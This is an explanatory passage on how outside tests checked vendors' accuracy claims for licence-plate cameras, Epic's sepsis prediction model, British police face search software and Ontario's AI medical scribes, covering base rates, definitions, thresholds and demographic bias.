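Police can check licence-plate alerts far more easily than gunshot alerts. Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and alert police when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles, and an officer can compare the reading with the photograph. Carscoops (2026) reports, from records that Business Insider obtained, that police in Roseville, California, did this for 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them.

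The 71% is a share of the alerts that flagged a vehicle as stolen or linked to a felony, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. Suppose a million cars pass, ten of them wanted, and the cameras read 99% of plates correctly. If one in 400 of the 10,000 misread plates matches a plate on the list, police get 25 false alerts and about ten true ones, so 71% of the alerts are wrong. Most alerts are wrong because the base rate is low, as with the bank's fraud alerts.

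According to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, Flock says that in optimal conditions its cameras correctly read more than 96% of the characters on plates. A standard Californian plate has seven characters, so at 96% each, and with independent errors, the cameras would get the whole plate right only about 75% of the time. The 96% counts characters and the 71% counts alerts, so the gap between them isn't evidence about how vendors' accuracy figures hold up in the field. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* nonetheless treats it as a sign that they don't. A buyer can learn little from the 96% about the alerts that officers will receive.

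TechSpot reports that Flock blamed Roseville's unusual camera setup, and internal emails show its engineers working on recurring errors. The Roseville Police Department says that officers never stop a car based on an alert alone. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, the cameras also failed to flag some wanted vehicles. The 71% figure does not include those failures.

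## A sepsis alert tested on a hospital's own records

A hospital's records usually show afterwards whether a patient developed sepsis, whereas police seldom learn what set off a gunshot alert. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and about one in three people who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that predicts sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use electronic record software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model based largely on Epic's own claims, because few others had tested it.

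Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software can alert a doctor or nurse. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an Epic nursing director told Siwicki that the score draws on 50 variables, including vital signs, test results and medication orders.

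### The Michigan test

The model runs inside a hospital's record system on confidential patient data, so outsiders could not test it through a public API, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done with face analysis. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system and an Epic customer, could test it because it had both the model's scores and records of what later happened to each patient. Its researchers worked for a customer, so this was not strictly a third-party audit, but they had no stake in selling the model.

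Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted it if the patient had a matching diagnosis code and, within six hours, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ damage. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, their published totals give this table:

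| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

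Many of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, which is 7% of all sepsis cases and one for every 38 patients it flagged.

### Which patients had sepsis

No single test determines whether a patient has sepsis, so the ground truth depends on the definition used. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that billing habits differ between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The two AUC figures therefore measure performance against different definitions of sepsis.

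Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the definition of sepsis matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they scored Epic's revised model against three definitions, using the same 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England. The predictive values are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alerts.

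| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |

Changing the definition moved the AUC by 0.09 and nearly doubled the predictive value. A vendor could honestly report any of the three rows. But Michigan's AUC of 0.63 was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. This comparison is rough because Dutta and colleagues tested a different version of the model.

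Sepsis-3, the definition Epic now uses, counts a patient as a case only if organ function has worsened and a clinician has ordered cultures (laboratory tests for infection) and given antibiotics. It therefore misses patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, and if the model had flagged one of them, the test would score the alert as false.

### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model takes these orders as input, its score crosses the threshold at three, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at five. A test that counts every score before five o'clock would record two hours' warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis an hour before the score crossed the threshold.

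The 2021 study counted scores in this way, up to the time the patient met the criteria. The university's press release suggests that the researchers excluded scores from after a clinician intervened, but a later study did that. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The strictest test excluded every score after the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

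| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients, the definition and the threshold are the same in every row. In the last row, the predictive value equals the base rate, so alerts sent at random would have been right just as often. The AUC of 0.87 came from the test least relevant to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review reported it as the model identifying high-risk patients correctly "87% of the time", which is not what an AUC measures.

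The model's use of doctors' orders explains at most part of the fall in AUC. An earlier cutoff also gives the model less data. The median septic patient had 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that drop came from relying on doctors' own suspicions. Whatever the cause, Epic's model had almost no predictive value at Michigan before doctors began treatment.

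A useful alert may have to come even earlier. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 three hours ahead could therefore alert clinicians four hours after they would have started treatment.

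### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted by Jercich, it said that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that a hospital should do first, and had picked a low threshold. Epic said that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check more patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use the model would probably have caught the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late.

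The threshold argument is weak. The AUC of 0.63 measures performance across all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. Kamran and colleagues add that Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts, and that Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8. The point about the 183 patients is fair, but it leaves out the 6,788 other patients whom staff would have had to assess.

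In 2024 Epic responded to the timing study by telling Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the model to cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and to give antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues trace the 44% to a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if care does not improve.

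The claim about antibiotics has firmer support. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency department patients (about 600, according to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*) to usual care or to care with the warning displayed, and those with the warning got antibiotics sooner. But the trial tested the alert together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to it, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no such improvement. A mediocre predictor may still be worth buying if it prompts a well-organised team to look at the patient again, but that benefit would not make the advertised AUC correct.

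### The revised model

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The study's publication therefore cannot have prompted the project, though it may have influenced the result. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs as the old model did. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients' data.

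Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the four systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
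|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the independent results mostly matched or beat the vendor's figures, which were AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three of Epic's own sites. The new version also did better than the old one on the same patients at all four systems, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A smaller 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi, which Dutta and colleagues summarise, had also found the new version better in an emergency department, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.77 for the old one.

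Most of the advantage also remains in the timing test that the first version failed. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of performance for Sepsis-3 when they dropped scores recorded after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. They concluded that the model did not do significantly worse on predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they dropped scores recorded after the first lactate order.

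The 60% sensitivity is somewhat inflated. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available, and excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%.

False alerts remain the main problem. Even in Oregon, which had the best predictive value, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the predictive value did not pass 50% at any threshold.

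The way a study counts alerts can change how well a model appears to perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a recent high score, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the alert for eight hours after it sounded, as many hospitals do, reduced the AUC to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alert silenced a later useful one.

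The hourly test is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, but it may be too harsh. Other teams that scored individual predictions got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over similar periods. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so the model earned no credit for giving higher scores in the first hours, when most of the sepsis occurred.

### Results by age, sex and race

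Age made the largest difference at Tufts. With the same threshold for everyone, the model missed 65% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 33% in those over 69. But among patients without sepsis, it flagged 32% of the older group and under 1% of the younger group. The AUC was 0.87 for the youngest group, which had only 54 cases, and 0.75 for the oldest.

Differences by sex and race were small. The AUC at Tufts was 0.86 for both men and women, 0.84 for white patients, 0.85 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Mass General Brigham's figures follow the same order, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found no group at their four systems for which the model did much worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate. But these comparisons have the same weakness as Sepsis-3, because if doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the test would leave out those cases and the model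 could look better for that group than it was.

### From one hospital to another

Michigan's 0.63 shows that a buyer could not count on getting Epic's original figures elsewhere, though those figures may still have been accurate for the hospitals and the definition that Epic used. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one later test of version 1, covering nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients resemble septic ones, so the model has more trouble telling them apart.

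*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported poor results in a different setting, two county emergency departments in Houston. Of 5,433 encounters with sepsis, only 550 (10%) had an alert in the six hours beforehand. The paper gives a sensitivity of 14.7%, but this figure excludes septic patients whose alerts came at other times. The researchers thought the racial make-up of their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black, had probably affected the result, but this is a guess because they did not report accuracy by race.

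The mix of patients can also change the AUC within a single hospital system. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these patients were at risk, and the model could easily rank them below the septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. For a hospital that wants alerts on its wards, the overall AUC would overstate the model's performance.

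Thresholds transfer between hospitals even less well than AUCs. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided this risk by storing the model's scores without showing them to clinicians. Any customer can do the same before switching on the alerts. Evidence from other hospitals can still help a hospital choose between versions, since version 2 performed better at every site that compared them. Yet in August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

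## The British police face search system tested in a government laboratory

British police, like many of Epic's customers, were running an old version of a product when outsiders tested it. Officers can use software from Cognitec, a German company, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The software returns a list of the people who look most similar. This is facial recognition in the strict sense, the task that Amazon said the academic auditors should have tested. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches of still images in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office.

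The Home Office, the interior ministry that buys the software for the police, made claims about it that were too vague to test. Its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) called face searches a key tool for identifying suspects "more quickly and accurately". The factsheet cited a South Wales Police study in which identifications took minutes instead of about 14 days, which is evidence of speed but not of accuracy. The ministry already had some evidence of bias when it published the factsheet. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that it tested the software in 2022, after an upgrade in 2021. Correct matches had risen sevenfold, but the software produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups.

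In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The customer, not the vendor, paid for this contracted audit. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the version the police use.

### Searches with a known answer

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, whom the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had recruited in 2022 for a test of another company's software. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s from the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 168 described themselves as white, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as mixed or other ethnicity. The pictures included portraits in the style of custody photographs, informal shots taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

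The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody photographs for the test database, split evenly between men and women and between white, Black and Asian people. This balance, which a real police database lacks, meant that no group could get more false matches simply because the database held more of its photographs.

The laboratory ran two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a portrait of the volunteer, and the software should have returned it. In the other 3,914, the laboratory had taken that portrait out, and the software should have returned nobody. The laboratory therefore knew the right answer every time, which police responding to a gunshot alert seldom do. Each kind of search gives one rate:

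true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person / searches where that person is in the database

false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone / searches where the person is not in the database

The first is one minus the false negative rate. The second is a false positive rate counted per search rather than per comparison, and each search compares the picture with about 180,000 others.

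### How the threshold decides the verdict

The software gives each candidate a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it returns nobody. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was almost no room for differences between groups. But without a threshold the software also returns candidates when the person it is looking for is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. The results with a threshold were as follows:

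| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
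| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it returned the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. At 0.8 that difference almost disappeared, but the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people and 9.9% for Black women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. Defenders and critics of the software could therefore each support their case by choosing which threshold and measure to quote.

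The size of the gap also depends on whether one uses a ratio or a difference in percentage points. At 0.8, the rate for Black people was well over 100 times the rate for white people, a difference of 5 percentage points. At 0.7, it was only about four times as high, but the difference was 39 percentage points. The ratio at 0.8 is also uncertain because the rate for white people was 0.04% with a standard error of the same size, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for every false match among 168 people.

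Neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it is 0.8 or lower. The *Summary* gives the chance of returning the right person as "over 99%" at the police's setting, and in the laboratory's table the software reached 99% only at those thresholds. The *Summary* also says that the software is more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold is 0.8 or lower, those circumstances include ordinary police work. The accuracy figure is true for these photographs, but it comes from a setting at which false positive rates differ greatly between groups, and the *Summary* gives no false positive rate.

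The laboratory considers a system equitable if it performs identically for every group, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they have no consequences for the people affected. At a setting of 0.85, it judged the differences in false positives too small to be significant. Only about eight of the 3,914 searches produced a false positive at that setting. Several of the eight may have involved the same volunteer, because each person appeared in about ten searches and a face that resembles a stranger's in one picture will often do so in another. The evidence about Black women therefore came from only 60 people, even though the test ran hundreds of searches with their pictures.

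The differences at 0.85 could be due to chance, but they run in the same direction as the clearly significant ones at 0.8, so the result does not prove equal treatment. A test with fewer volunteers would have found fewer significant differences, making the second criterion easier to meet. After the laboratory's 2023 test of software from the Japanese company NEC, the Metropolitan Police relied on this kind of result to claim that there was no statistically significant bias. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that others disputed that interpretation.

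### Whose pictures the police submit

A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, because the software tends to confuse people who look alike. The number of people wrongly listed in each group therefore depends partly on whose pictures the police submit.

The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.7, looking at the top candidate in searches where every candidate was wrong. It first assumed equal numbers of searches for all six groups, then assumed that searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The first row below comes from the arrest counts it used.

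| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests | 69% | 13% | 9% | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| Share of false top candidates, equal searches | 4% | 8% | 12% | 37% | 19% | 20% |
| Share of false top candidates, searches like arrests | 29% | 14% | 16% | 9% | 27% | 4% |

If every group is searched equally often, Black women are the largest group among the people wrongly listed. If searches follow arrests, white men are the largest group, even though the software makes the fewest errors on them. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the make-up of the searches can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the number of people affected, but the last row still shows the bias. Black women's share of the false candidates is about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's is less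 than half of theirs.

### From the laboratory to a doorbell camera

The test pictures were better than most that the police have. The volunteers generally faced the camera, and the laboratory cropped each picture with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so a threshold that suits these pictures may not suit others. Police inspectors later found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The custody photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of those collected between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for face searches.

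The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If each comparison has the same small chance *p* of producing a false match, independently of the others, then for a database of *N* photographs

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

On this assumption, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photographs. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches are concentrated on certain faces and the police database has a different mix of people. Still, the laboratory's false positive rates are unlikely to hold on the national database.

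The laboratory tested only the software. In practice, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each possible match. The Home Office says these checks protect the public from the bias. They should remove many false matches, but the laboratory did not measure how many, or whether the operators and officers make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

Records of real searches can't fill this gap. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches of the police database and a separate database of child abuse images, a rate of 2%. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the other 98% include searches for people who were in neither database. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports inspectors' figures for the whole UK. In the year to March 2026, 74% of 291,341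 searches returned at least one possible match, but that figure includes both correct and false matches.

Alerts from live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, are easier to check because officers can stop the person and establish their identity. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. That is a positive predictive value of 99.5%, but the figure does not apply to searches of the national database, because the live system uses different software and a much shorter list of people. It also leaves out wanted people who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

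### Police reverse a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the month after making it.

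The laboratory results suggest that many of the lost leads were false. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 eliminated all the false positives and lost only about 8% of the correct matches. But on blurred CCTV images the right person also gets a lower score, so the police may have lost many good leads too. The figures of 56% and 14% do not distinguish good leads from bad ones, so someone would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches to find out. The council's documents acknowledged that bias fell but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

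Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the same documents. This is weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on December 4, 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the commissioners who oversee local police forces, said the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office had commissioned a rigorous test and eventually published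 it in full, but it also controlled when the results came out. The police could therefore change the threshold and change it back without the regulator knowing there was a problem.

### The vendor's reply and the American tests

Cognitec did not dispute the results but objected, as Amazon had, that the tested version was out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes a marketing manager, Elke Oberg, who said that version 5.5 dated from 2020 and that several upgrades had since improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". The current version was 5.9. The objection does not weaken the test, which was meant to examine what the police were using, but the results may be of little use in judging what Cognitec sells today. Customers who do not upgrade are partly responsible. Police in New South Wales, Australia,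 licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it only in 2025.

The best public evidence of Cognitec's progress comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that regularly tests face recognition algorithms. NIST runs all the algorithms vendors submit on the same photographs, so a buyer can compare companies or follow one company over several years. NIST began publishing results by demographic group at the end of 2019, after *Gender Shades* had drawn attention to differences in accuracy between groups. Cognitec's software makes the most false matches for West African women aged 65 and over. The false match rate for this group fell from 1.9% for an algorithm Cognitec submitted in 2018 to 0.5% for one it submitted in 2024.

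Large differences between groups persist even in the best software. CaraComp cites an article from the Federation of American Scientists about the top-performing system in NIST's tests as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio this large is possible even if both rates are low, as with Cognitec's results at 0.8.

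NIST tests the algorithms that vendors choose to submit, which may not be the ones their customers use. Cognitec's 2024 submission belongs to a different series of algorithms than those in its police product. Oberg said its accuracy and bias fell somewhere between those of versions 5.5 and 5.9. The NIST results therefore support the claim that Cognitec's technology has improved, but they do not measure version 5.9.

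According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), two British forces knew from NIST's results that NEC's algorithm performed well in general, but went to the National Physical Laboratory to find out how it performed in the ways they used it. The campaign group StopWatch reports that, for searches of still images, the laboratory found a true positive identification rate of 100% and no significant difference by gender or ethnicity.

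### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, to replace Cognitec's. It held an open competition in which bidders' accuracy counted, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the laboratory repeated its searches with the same photographs. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right person was 3,981. Any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group. (Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.)

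Outside that range, Idemia's software showed differences between groups, but they were smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold that gave false positives in 2.0% of searches, the rate was 1.5% for white people, 2.4% for Black people and 3.8% for Black women, and the laboratory found none of these differences significant. Cognitec's software had a similar overall rate, 2.7%, at a threshold of 0.8, but far wider gaps between groups. At a much higher threshold, Idemia's software found only 95% of people overall, with rates of 97.4% for Asian, 95.2% for white and 92.5% for Black volunteers, and some of these differences were significant.

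The new algorithm is clearly better on these photographs, but a perfect result also means the test was too easy to find the algorithm's limits. Worse photographs would lower the match scores of the right people, and a larger database would raise the highest match scores of the wrong people. Either change could close the gap between these scores, where the threshold has to be set.

The Home Office's description of the result became less careful over time. In December 2025 its summary reported settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance", which is accurate for the test. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was calling the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That wording leaves out the settings, the 401 volunteers and the picture quality, and one laboratory test does not support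 it.

The Home Office had expected the replacement to be operating in 2026, but now says that forces can introduce it from 2027. After the laboratory's findings, it requested an inspection by the police inspectorate, which reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks that the Home Office relies on. Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the police's term for these searches). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

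The government also plans a new law on police use of such technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards, and ministers have promised to require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. Cognitec's software would have passed such a test for false positives at a threshold of 0.9 and failed it at 0.8, so the requirement will protect people only if the test uses the same threshold as the police.

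## AI note-takers for doctors examined by Ontario's auditor general

When the Canadian province of Ontario chose AI note-takers for its doctors, it let the vendors run the test themselves, whereas the Home Office had a national laboratory test its new face search software before police began using it. The note-takers, known as AI scribes, record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note for the patient's medical record. A wrong drug or a missing symptom in that note can mislead whoever treats the patient next.

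Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved a list of 20 vendors that doctors could buy from starting in April 2025, though doctors can still buy other products. To get on the list, vendors had to attest that their systems met certain requirements, such as generating comprehensive notes. OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors adopt digital tools, worked on the criteria. Its chief medical officer called the list "a curated selection built around real-world clinical needs", according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025).

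Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined the purchase as part of a wider audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on May 12, 2026. Her staff read the request for bids, the vendors' submissions, the scores and the evaluators' comments, and they interviewed staff at Supply Ontario. They could see how the buyer had checked the vendors' claims, but they did not test any scribe themselves, so the error counts in the audit come from the buyer's own test. The audit gives only totals, so doctors cannot learn from it how their own scribe did, and no vendor had to answer publicly for its results.

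### Two simulated consultations

Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor ran them through its own system and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, the provincial health agency, then judged whether each note was accurate and complete. They could compare the notes with what the speakers had said, but clinicians may disagree about whether a missing detail is an error.

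All 20 approved products made errors. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes stated that the doctor had found no masses, though the recordings did not mention this. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those did so in both.

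The share of products counted as having omissions is therefore 85% or 30%, depending on the counting rule. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence spoke, uses the lower figure. Of the 40 notes, 23 left out such details.

The vendors produced the notes offline, with no evaluator watching. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditors pointed out that a vendor could still have altered them or processed a recording several times. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 40% of its notes, and its errors vary from one run to the next. If the vendor runs a recording five times, the chance of getting at least one note without a serious error is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%. The vendor could submit that note and truthfully state that it was unedited. There is no evidence that any vendor did this. But the vendors had an incentive to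 submit their best work, so the errors are unlikely to make the 2024 products look worse on these recordings than they were.

### How little accuracy counted

Supply Ontario scored the bids out of 530 points and required at least 371. The auditors published the maximum for each criterion and the average score of the 20 approved vendors:

| Criterion | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
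| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points and bias controls 2%, and neither had a minimum score. A vendor with zero for accuracy, bias controls and security could still have scored 407 and passed. Without any points for its presence in Ontario, a vendor would have needed every other point to reach 371.

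Supply Ontario left one vendor, Heidi Health, off its first list. In an open letter to clinicians, Heidi Health (2025) complained that the procurement process was "so divorced from the clinicians at the frontlines". The company has since joined the list, which had grown to 29 vendors according to Supply Ontario's web page *Tender-20123*.

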